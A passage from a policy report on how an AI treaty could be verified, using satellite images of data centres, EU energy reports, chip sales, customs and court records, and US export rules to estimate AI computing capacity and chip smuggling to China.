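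Images rarely reveal who is using a site. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from cloud companies, often under secret agreements. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing power equivalent to an estimated 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but states only that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. If a treaty limited each developer's training runs, inspectors would not know whose limit applied to the site. They also couldn't assume that all the chips were being used for one model, because a data centre can run many jobs at once.

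### What satellites show at Horinger

American sites are an easier test of the method because permits, local news and executives' public statements are available for them. Horinger, a Huawei site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is a harder test. Its construction history, taken from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), shows how much outsiders can reconstruct. The last two rows are projections.

| Date | Event | Total IT power | Total H100e |
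|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 operating | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 operating | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 operating | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | Building 2 expected to operate | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 | Building 6 expected to operate | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The analysts looked for signs of activity to decide whether a building was operating. Satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. Cooling towers in use may also give off visible water vapour. In March 2026 the towers at Building 4 gave off no visible vapour and a crane still stood over the building, so the analysts judged that it was not yet running at full capacity. In May they saw cars parked outside and coloured traces on the fans.

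The images show only that Building 4 began full operation sometime between early March and mid-May, a period more than twice as long as the 29-day training run described earlier. By late August 2026 there were only seven high-resolution images of the site, enough to follow its construction but far too few for continuous monitoring.

Epoch AI published a report on the site in November 2026. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology website Xataka, summarises it. Four buildings have dense cooling, with a combined capacity of 286 MW, and three of them are operating. The buildings hold an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its older 910B chips. The analysts compared the 286 MW figure with two other estimates, 304 MW based on the substation and 230 MW based on the backup generators. Both are within a factor of 1.4 of it.

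The table lists 216 MW, not 286 MW, for the same four buildings, probably because it adjusts for empty racks. A reported 76 per cent of the racks in the Horinger area are in use, and 76 per cent of 286 MW is about 217 MW. So the estimate of computing capacity depends partly on a figure from China that cannot be checked by satellite. If every rack were full, the three operating buildings would have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

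The choice of chip matters even more. At Horinger, one H100e uses about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power, compared with 1.45 kilowatts for an actual H100. Xataka cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. If the same buildings secretly held those Nvidia chips, their capacity would be around 200,000 H100e, but they would look the same in satellite images.

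Epoch AI's estimates can be roughly compared with official Chinese figures. According to China Daily, the wider Horinger cluster, which includes data centres in Hohhot and Ulanqab, had 273,000 petaflops of "intelligent" (AI) computing capacity in May 2026. One petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, so this is about 138,000 H100e if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or 276,000 if it refers to 16-bit. Epoch AI's autumn estimates for the Huawei and VNET sites add up to 204,000 H100e. The official figure is therefore plausible but too vague to confirm the estimates, especially since the dates differ and the cluster contains other data centres.

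For a treaty, the most useful finding may be that Horinger has only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The errors discussed here are too small to account for that gap. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the national total at 2.8 million H100e, of which Horinger has only about 3 per cent. Even so, if all of Horinger's chips worked on one model at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days.

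### Checking what companies claim

Analysts can also use satellite images to check specific statements without estimating computing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checks statements about a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and builders were still putting up metal supports in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", so a treaty would have to define each stage of construction.

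The same report describes a case closer to an inspection. In 2025 xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. In July the authorities approved 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The check worked because the permit limited something that anyone could count from above. A treaty that limited cooling towers or substations would be equally easy to check, but it would limit computing only indirectly, since a developer could still add computing power by installing more efficient chips.

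Researchers disagree about how much images can reveal beyond such counts. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that analysts could learn little from images about the number and type of chips or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot show the chips but considers rough estimates of capacity feasible. Epoch AI calculated a capacity of 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The Federation's report isn't an entirely independent assessment of the method, because its author had helped to analyse images for Epoch AI's database.

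Cost is a smaller obstacle for governments than for researchers. A recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, so an agency could buy images of 100 sites every month for a few million dollars a year at most. Cloud and smoke can block the view, and interpreting the images takes training.

Ordinary satellite images show construction much better than activity inside a finished building. Thermal images might reveal more. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, records them at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, and the Federation suggests using such images to study working data centres. A hot building would show that the computers were busy, but not whether they were training a model.

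### Compulsory energy reports in the EU

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data-centre operators to disclose information about their facilities' energy performance, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The rules apply to any data centre whose computers have an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, which is enough for only about 340 H100s. Satellite analysts start to struggle with data centres below 100 MW, which is 200 times the EU threshold.

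The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due every year by 15 May. Operators must report each site's owner, municipality, opening date, installed computing power, floor area, and energy and water consumption. The energy figures are particularly useful because they show how heavily the computers ran, which cannot be worked out from a site's fans and substations. For example, if a site reported that its 100 MW of installed computing equipment used 700 gigawatt-hours in a year, the equipment would have run at an average of 80 per cent of capacity.

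However, an annual total is too coarse to reveal a training run that lasts a month. The form also doesn't cover which AI chips a site has or what they were used for. The rating operators use to report server performance was designed for ordinary processors and would be hard to convert into H100e.

Many operators didn't report. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counts 770 reports in the first round, covering 35 per cent of an estimated 2,199 data centres. The reporting rate varied widely between countries.

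| Country | Estimated data centres | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Six countries contributed no usable data, including Estonia, which sent only ranges instead of exact figures. The percentages measure compliance only approximately, because the number of data centres comes partly from a voluntary online directory. Some of the 770 were also too small to fall under the EU rule. Germany, for instance, requires reports from data centres of 300 kilowatts or more. Still, the legal duty to report evidently did not ensure good coverage, at least in its first year, although it applies to far smaller sites than Epoch AI's database covers.

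The reports that did arrive contain obvious errors. The data centres had an average of 17,075 kilowatts of installed computing power. Their computers used an average of 15.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, which is equivalent to 1,764 kilowatts running continuously. These averages imply that the equipment ran at only 10 per cent of capacity, while the medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect, imply about 48 per cent. Some operators probably entered their figures in the wrong unit. The assessment attributes similar oddities in its results to outliers and possible confusion over units.

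Access to these reports is much more restricted than access to satellite data. The European Commission can see every report, and each member state can see those from its own territory, but both must keep information about individual sites confidential. The public gets only national and EU-wide figures, such as the number of reporting data centres, their total installed power and their average efficiency. The top size category starts at 10 MW, so a site of 12 MW and one of 1,000 MW would appear in the same group. According to the Commission, an efficiency rating scheme for data centres was due for adoption in the second quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission met that date.

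| | Epoch AI's database | EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Worldwide, but mostly the United States | EU |
| Size of site | Mainly large sites | 500 kilowatts and above |
| Who supplies the figures | Outside analysts | Operators |
| Power | Estimated capacity | Installed capacity and annual consumption |
| AI chips | Estimated | Not reported |
| Frequency | As new evidence appears | Once a year |
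| Public access | Individual sites | National and EU totals |

Operators' reports and satellite images would be more useful together. Suppose an operator told the EU that its computers had an installed power of 40 MW, but satellite images suggested 100 MW. The difference would be well beyond the usual error in the satellite estimate and would give an inspector good reason to visit. If the operator had reported 80 MW, the difference would be within the usual error, and the images alone could not show that the report was false. For a site that buys its power from the grid, the electricity supplier's meter could provide a more precise check. The Commission could already compare reports with satellite estimates for sites in the EU, but it would need new rules before it could share the figures with a treaty body.

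## Chip sales, customs records and smuggling cases as evidence of where AI chips go

Satellite images can show roughly how much power a data centre draws, but not which chips it contains. Sales figures, customs records and court cases can help answer that by tracing chips from the factory. Much of this evidence exists because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions gave officials, journalists and researchers a reason to look for *diversion*, the movement of export-controlled chips from a lawful buyer or route to a forbidden destination.

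### Bookkeeping for chips

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips lawfully sold and found in place

If a manufacturer made 1,000 chips and inspectors found 900 of them with their lawful buyers, 100 would be unaccounted for. Inspectors would need to ask about those 100, but they could not count them all as smuggled, because some might be in a warehouse, on a ship or on a scrap heap.

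Outsiders rarely know how many chips a company has made, so they often estimate the number by dividing its revenue by an average price. This works badly when chips differ in price per unit of computing power. China lawfully imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the capacity of these chips at about 220,000 H100e, or about $82,000 per H100e. The same report puts the largest alleged smuggling case at 141,000 H100e in servers worth $2.5 billion, or about $18,000 per H100e. An analyst who applied the second price to the H20 revenue would overestimate the capacity of those chips more than fourfold.

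Epoch AI also estimates who owns the world's AI chips. It puts the computing capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, or about 3 per cent of the global stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million H100e. If smuggled chips were estimated by subtracting known chips from the global stock, a 3 per cent error in the global figure would be as large as the smuggled quantity. The calculation is more useful for a single buyer, whose imports and equipment can be counted.

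### Megaspeed's missing processors

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies using chips in Southeast Asian data centres. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued equipment at Megaspeed's sites that was equivalent to about 86,000 processors:

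136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 processors not catalogued

That is 37 per cent of the imports. Epoch AI counts the 50,000 processors as about 111,000 H100e, assuming most of them were B200s, a newer Nvidia chip worth about 2.5 H100e. The 50,000 processors could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 13 days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

The gap does not prove that anyone moved the processors to China. Megaspeed could still have all of them if Nvidia's staff visited before the last deliveries arrived or did not visit every site. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that between zero and 50,000 of the processors reached China.

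The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (Linda Ikeji's Blog, 2026) reports that the company has denied illegally diverting chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that critics have faulted the Commerce Department for not adding Megaspeed to its trade blacklist.

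The inventory also came from the seller, which has a commercial interest in its customers' good standing. A treaty body would want to send its own inspectors and have them record serial numbers. With only totals, inspectors could tell that 50,000 processors were missing but could not identify one found elsewhere.

Even a thorough inspection shows only where chips are on the day of the visit. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI includes those chips among the alleged smuggling cases.

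### Laptops and AI servers under one code

Customs records cover far more buyers than any inspector could visit. Customs authorities classify goods with numerical codes whose first six digits are the same in most countries, but no six-digit code isolates AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* explains that heading 8471 covers computers, from laptops to AI servers, and heading 8473 covers their parts. Nvidia classifies its servers under 8471.50 and its separate accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30. The article also reproduces a post describing a pattern typical of AI chips under another subheading, 8471.80, so an analyst who checks only one subheading could miss some shipments.

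Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under heading 8471 show how much a customs record leaves open.

| Month | Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | $3.4 million |
| March 2024 | $402 million |
| March 2025 | $1,874 million |

The increase between the last two dates was about $1.47 billion. That could represent 47,000 AI chips in servers at $31,000 per chip, roughly the price in the largest smuggling case, or 2.1 million laptops at $700 each. Malaysia has about 34 million people and was unlikely to need that many extra laptops in one month, so servers probably account for most of the increase.

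But the servers could have been imported lawfully. Malaysia was building data centres, many of them for Chinese customers, and buyers had reason to stock up before new American export rules were due to take effect in May 2025. The figures show that a lot of valuable equipment arrived in Malaysia, but not whether it stayed there. Countries can add their own digits to the codes, and a separate code for AI servers would at least exclude laptops from the total.

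Analysts can also compare both countries' records of the same trade, such as Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded imports from Taiwan. The two figures often differ for innocent reasons. The importer usually includes freight and insurance in the value, and goods that leave in March may arrive in April. If Taiwan recorded $100 million and Malaysia $105 million, shipping costs could explain the difference, but a Malaysian figure of only $60 million would need investigation. Goods in a free trade zone complicate the comparison because they have not formally entered the country and may not appear in its import figures.

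Malaysian customs officers found AI chips in such a zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport on 5 June 2026. The paperwork listed computer components, but the shipment contained 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million), according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The servers were bound for another Asian country. The customs department did not name the country, the manufacturer of the chips or the people behind the shipment.

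A search of customs records for AI servers would have missed this shipment because its description was false. The discovery also adds little to an estimate of smuggling, because nobody outside the investigation can convert the 72 servers into H100e without the chip model, and chips held by police or customs have not reached their buyer.

### Fifty shipments

Some trade data describe individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used such data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, almost the same as the single consignment in Kuala Lumpur.

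C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts. Because these records come from China itself, they are better evidence that chips arrived there than an export document from a third country. They also identify the buyers, most of which have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

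Both totals almost certainly understate the trade, since C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. The $2.5 billion that American prosecutors allege in a single case is 187 times the value of the 50 shipments. The comparison is rough, because the alleged scheme may have used routes that the 50 shipments did not, but it suggests that customs records alone show very little of the trade, although they do give investigators dates and routes to follow up.

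### Two cases account for most of the evidence

Epoch AI starts its estimate with alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which it compiled from indictments and investigative journalism. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

| Case | Chips | H100e | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 | Indictment; the main defendant has pleaded not guilty |
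| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Press reports and a criminal investigation; the company denies diversion |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 | Prosecutions and press reports |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

The first two cases make up 89 per cent of the total computing capacity, and neither had led to a conviction when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. Some smaller cases rest on firmer evidence, including one in which a plea deal supports the belief that 1,776 H100s reached China.

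In March 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. They accuse the co-founder of masterminding a scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. The case does not name Supermicro itself (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

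Even if the allegations are true, some of the $2.5 billion worth of servers may not have reached China. The indictment explicitly alleges that they did only for $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, which left in April and May 2025. Epoch AI infers from other passages that prosecutors believe at least half of the chips arrived, so its model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

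Large orders can also fail. In another case Gerut describes, prosecutors allege that three people ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, but a company's compliance checks stopped the purchase. In a Florida case, prosecutors said that 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China, and the authorities disrupted two further attempts. Epoch AI counts the 400 chips and excludes attempts known to have failed.

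Government penalties are also a poor measure of chip smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also enforces export controls, announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026, but the two largest cases Gerut describes involved chipmaking equipment and chip design technology, not finished AI chips.

### Dividing by an unknown number

To get from known cases to all smuggling, Epoch AI has to estimate how many cases nobody has discovered. Its reasoning amounts to:

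smuggled compute = compute in known cases × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

Using the middle of each range approximates the calculation. Three-quarters of the Supermicro capacity is about 106,000 H100e, and half of Megaspeed's is about 55,000. Adding 30,000 from the smaller cases gives 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reporting is about 80 per cent accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000. Dividing by a detection rate of 25 per cent gives about 610,000 H100e.

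Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation instead of using midpoints. The simulation repeats the calculation many times with random values from each range and records how often each result occurs. The median on this side is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate affects the answer more than anything else, as the table shows for two different starting points.

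| Detection rate | If all 282,000 H100e reached China | If 153,000 H100e did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI bases its median estimate of 25 per cent partly on the rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about 33 per cent). It argues that detection should be more common than in some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but it supports a high detection rate by volume only if a few large operations smuggle most of the chips. The report gives the upper end of its range as 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a note.

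Delays also affect the detection rate. In the Supermicro case, the American government put shipments to the alleged front company on hold long before an indictment made the allegations public. Some smuggling from 2025 may become known only in later years, so the share detected so far could be lower than the share investigators will eventually detect.

### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI made a second estimate from the market for restricted chips inside China, where selling them is not illegal. Journalists can find the sellers because they have to be visible to customers. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops the following month and spoke to 11. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

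The calculation is:

smuggled chips per year = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that go through sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers of smuggled chips, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Both ranges come from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A middle case might have 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, for a total of 120,000. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through such sellers, which would raise the total to about 146,000.

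The full range is much wider, from fewer than 8,000 chips with the lowest values to 1.8 million with the highest, before any adjustment for chips that bypass the sellers. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the range shows how little can be inferred about volume from a count of shops.

There is less evidence on the number of sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widens the range to 20 to 200. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the H20 restrictions were in force. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China in those months, about $400 million of it through one company. For the two years combined, the resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90 per cent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

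### Why the combined figure is 660,000

The diversion estimate of 530,000 H100 equivalents and the resale estimate of 700,000 should describe the same quantity, since a smuggled chip must leave its lawful route and then reach a buyer. Epoch AI combines them into a median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is closer to the resale estimate, even though Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate.

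This happens because Epoch AI averages the random draws from the two simulations rather than the two medians. Suppose each of two methods is equally likely to give 300, 500 or 1,000, so the median of each is 500. The nine possible pairs have averages of 300, 400, 400, 500, 650, 650, 750, 750 and 1,000, so the median is now 650. The median rises because a few very high values raise the average in many pairs. The interval also becomes narrower because two very high values seldom occur together.

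The narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent, which is doubtful. Both rely heavily on the same few newspapers, and some cases appear in both. If journalists had exaggerated the trade, both estimates would be too high. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval suggests. Epoch AI also says the total almost certainly exceeds 300,000 H100e, although its own interval implies about a 5 per cent chance that it is below 290,000.

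Epoch AI says the known cases equal about a quarter of the computing capacity that China imported lawfully or made itself, which implies that those sources supplied roughly 1.2 million H100e. Smuggled chips would then make up 19 per cent of China's total capacity at the bottom of the interval, 35 per cent at the median and 57 per cent at the top. A monitor who relied on lawful sales and domestic production could miss that share.

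### Estimates from the same family

Two other public estimates are lower than Epoch AI's, but their intervals overlap with it. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for CNAS, and Aqib Zakaria made the other for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The figures below come from Epoch AI's comparison.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | Uses CNAS figure | 169,000 |
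| Chips smuggled in 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Total H100e to end of 2025 | No estimate | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% interval for the total | | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's total is 47 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only about 23 per cent higher in number of chips, mainly because the two make different assumptions about which models were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer models such as the B200, while ChinaTalk assumes more were H100s. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available model, which supports Epoch AI's assumption.

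Agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model was inspired by CNAS's work and uses several ranges from it. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips a typical seller handles, the other two estimates would also be partly wrong.

### Computing power that China rents

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting servers in another country. None of the three estimates covers this, and American rules generally allowed it until November 2026. Singh cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

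Even perfect records of where chips are would not show who uses them. A former OpenAI researcher claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Even if the claim is true, it wouldn't by itself be evidence of smuggling, because the companies could have rented the chips abroad.

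### What the United States now collects

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader system that divided the world into three tiers. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that 18 close allies faced almost no limits and that countries under an arms embargo, such as China, could receive no advanced chips. Most other countries had caps. A data-centre provider in the middle tier could exceed its cap if it met security standards and accepted strict reporting rules. Companies from allied countries with permission to build above the caps also had to keep 75 per cent of their AI computing power in allied countries.

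To enforce the caps and the 75 per cent rule, the Commerce Department would have needed an up-to-date record of who owned chips in each country. That record might have become the closest thing to a global register, although only one government would have held it. No one had yet enforced the caps or the rule when the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would scrap them.

The formal withdrawal came in November 2026, as part of a new rule with a narrower purpose. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance:

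TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

At the H100's dense 8-bit speed, this gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. In 16-bit arithmetic the speed halves and the number of bits doubles, so the result is the same, which avoids the ambiguity about precision in Biden's 2023 order. The new threshold corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 750, from TechCrunch. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a cluster of this size would need more than five years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, so the rule covers many customers that could never break a cap at that level.

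The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau considers diversion likely. According to law firm summaries, it creates several new records.

| Situation | Who supplies the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed sale to an American-owned user in one of the five countries | Exporter, in monthly reports to the bureau | Parties to the sale, their ultimate parent companies and the destination |
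| Sale to a foreign data centre | Data centre, to the exporter, which must be able to produce it | Checks on who owns or controls the data centre's customers |
| Computing power used only to recommend products or content | Supplier, to the bureau | Name of the Chinese or other restricted company, TPP provided and checks made |

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the monthly reports are due on the first business day of the month after each transaction. That would be soon enough to record chips before a new owner finished a long training run on them. But the reports cover only new transactions, so they will not list chips that arrived earlier.

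The customer checks add information that sales records lack. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the exporter must presume that a prohibited customer will use the chips unless the exporter can resolve the doubt, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), so the data centre has a strong commercial reason to answer. But the answers are self-reported, and the exporter that receives them wants to make the sale.

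Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Their applications could give the bureau its first broad picture of this market. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the "significant volume" that triggers this requirement, although the 12 million threshold is a reasonable guess.

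The rule also requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise. This should give the bureau more information about the "chips made" part of the calculation, including chips that foreign companies design but outside factories produce.

The bureau is also growing. The administration has asked for 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, which Gerut says would double the export control workforce. Congress has provided for new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. More officers could visit more buyers, but investigations usually take years. The United States collects all this information to keep chips from China and a few other countries, so China would have little reason to accept it as neutral evidence under a treaty.

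### A register in Malaysia

Governments that host data centres often know less than the US government does. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details of the Chinese customers using the country's data centres, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Operators had never had to disclose them. An analyst told the newspaper that most operators had also signed confidentiality agreements, and that companies that rent out only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the computers.

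Malaysia plans to make data centres report the number of AI chips they import and the electricity they use. The two figures could usefully be checked against each other. Assuming 1,450 watts of IT power per H100, as earlier, 10,000 H100s running at full capacity for a year would need about 127 gigawatt-hours, or 178 with cooling and other overheads at a less efficient site. If an operator declared 10,000 H100s and used 300 gigawatt-hours, other equipment must have used the rest.

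This check is weaker because the plan will require operators to declare only chips subject to US export controls. The extra electricity could have gone to Chinese chips or ordinary servers, which they would not have to declare. The bill for the wider data-centre law was not due to reach parliament until 2027. The analyst thought Malaysia's first priority should be a secure reporting system that lets operators identify themselves to the authorities without exposing their customers' secrets.

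### Chips that report their location

Several bills in the US Congress aim to make chips easier to trace. Tang reports that one Senate proposal would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips, and Gerut lists the Chip Security Act among the bills under discussion in May 2026. That act would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location.

One method uses the time a message takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

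maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore received a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after querying it, the chip could be at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China. A slow reply would prove much less, because a busy network also causes delays.

If Megaspeed's 50,000 uncatalogued processors had been built to respond to regular checks of this kind, an inspector would have known within days whether they were still in Southeast Asia. The result would depend on the security of the key inside the chip rather than on a customs description or the buyer's word. However, the many chips already in use may lack the necessary features, and knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is computing. Foreign governments might also object to an American-designed chip that regularly reports to an American company or agency,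 unless they could run some of the servers themselves.

### Pax Silica

The governments with the most information about chip supply chains have begun to cooperate more closely through Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. On 15 November 2026 ten countries signed its San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Anews reports that they want to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure and depend less on unreliable suppliers. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

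The signatories agreed to set up working groups on supply chains and security, among other subjects. These groups would be well suited to comparing export and import records, but the reported terms don't require signatories to share data on chips. The day after Singapore signed, the Commerce Department released the rule that names Singapore as a likely place for diversion. The ten signatories do not include China, Malaysia or Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

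## What the existing data could and could not verify

A treaty body could use parts of most of the eight sources described so far, although none of them was designed to check an AI treaty. The table compares them on six points drawn from the test-ban network. The row on compute reporting covers only the EU's rule, because the US rule ended in January 2025.

| Source | Coverage | Independence from the party observed | Authentication | Speed | Access | Duty to supply data |
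|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident monitor | Incidents in the press | Partial: some stories rest on company disclosures | OECD does not verify the reports | Days after press coverage | Public | None |
| Government alert channels | Incidents that a government or company chooses to report | Low | No published method | No published deadline | Participants | Voluntary |
| Network of AI safety institutes | A few released models | High for the tests, but developers control access to unreleased models | Members can repeat one another's tests | Months | Methods public, sensitive results withheld | Voluntary |
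| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies | Low | Recipients can try out a reported flaw | Not published | Members | Voluntary |
| EU compute notifications | Models above 10^25 FLOP for the EU market | Low | Commission can demand records | Two weeks | Commission | Legal |
| Epoch AI's model database | 38% of listed models have a compute figure | High for the arithmetic, low for most of the inputs | Readers can check the published sources | About two weeks for major models | Public | None |
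| Data-centre datasets | About 46% of world AI capacity (Epoch AI); 35% of EU sites (energy reports) | High for satellite images, low for operators' reports | Anyone can buy the images | Weeks to a year | Epoch AI's data public, EU site reports confidential | Legal in the EU only |
| Chip sales, customs and court records | Unknown; perhaps 25% of smuggling | Partial: sellers, customs services and prosecutors | Officials can compare two countries' records | Months to years | Mixed | Legal for traders |

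The most independent sources leave out much of what a treaty would limit. Satellite images do not depend on what developers report, but they show buildings and cooling fans, not chips or training runs. Detailed information about training runs and capabilities comes from the companies, in notices to the EU or exchanges within the Forum.

A separate weakness is that only one arrangement, the US-China alert channel, includes both the US and Chinese governments. China belongs to neither the institutes' network nor the Forum. The EU's rule applies to companies from both countries, but only for models they offer in Europe.

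### Notification of large training runs

Suppose the two countries agreed to notify each other before starting any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Shih and colleagues describe three complementary ways to verify compliance: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, which rely roughly on inspectors, technical proofs and equipment, respectively. They add that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

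Existing data could help check the notices countries send. If China announced a run on 50,000 chips at a named site, satellite images could show whether the site had enough cooling for them. The EU's notifications could provide a second figure for models sold in Europe. But none of the eight sources would reliably reveal a run a country had not announced, unless the developer later released the model and described how it was trained.

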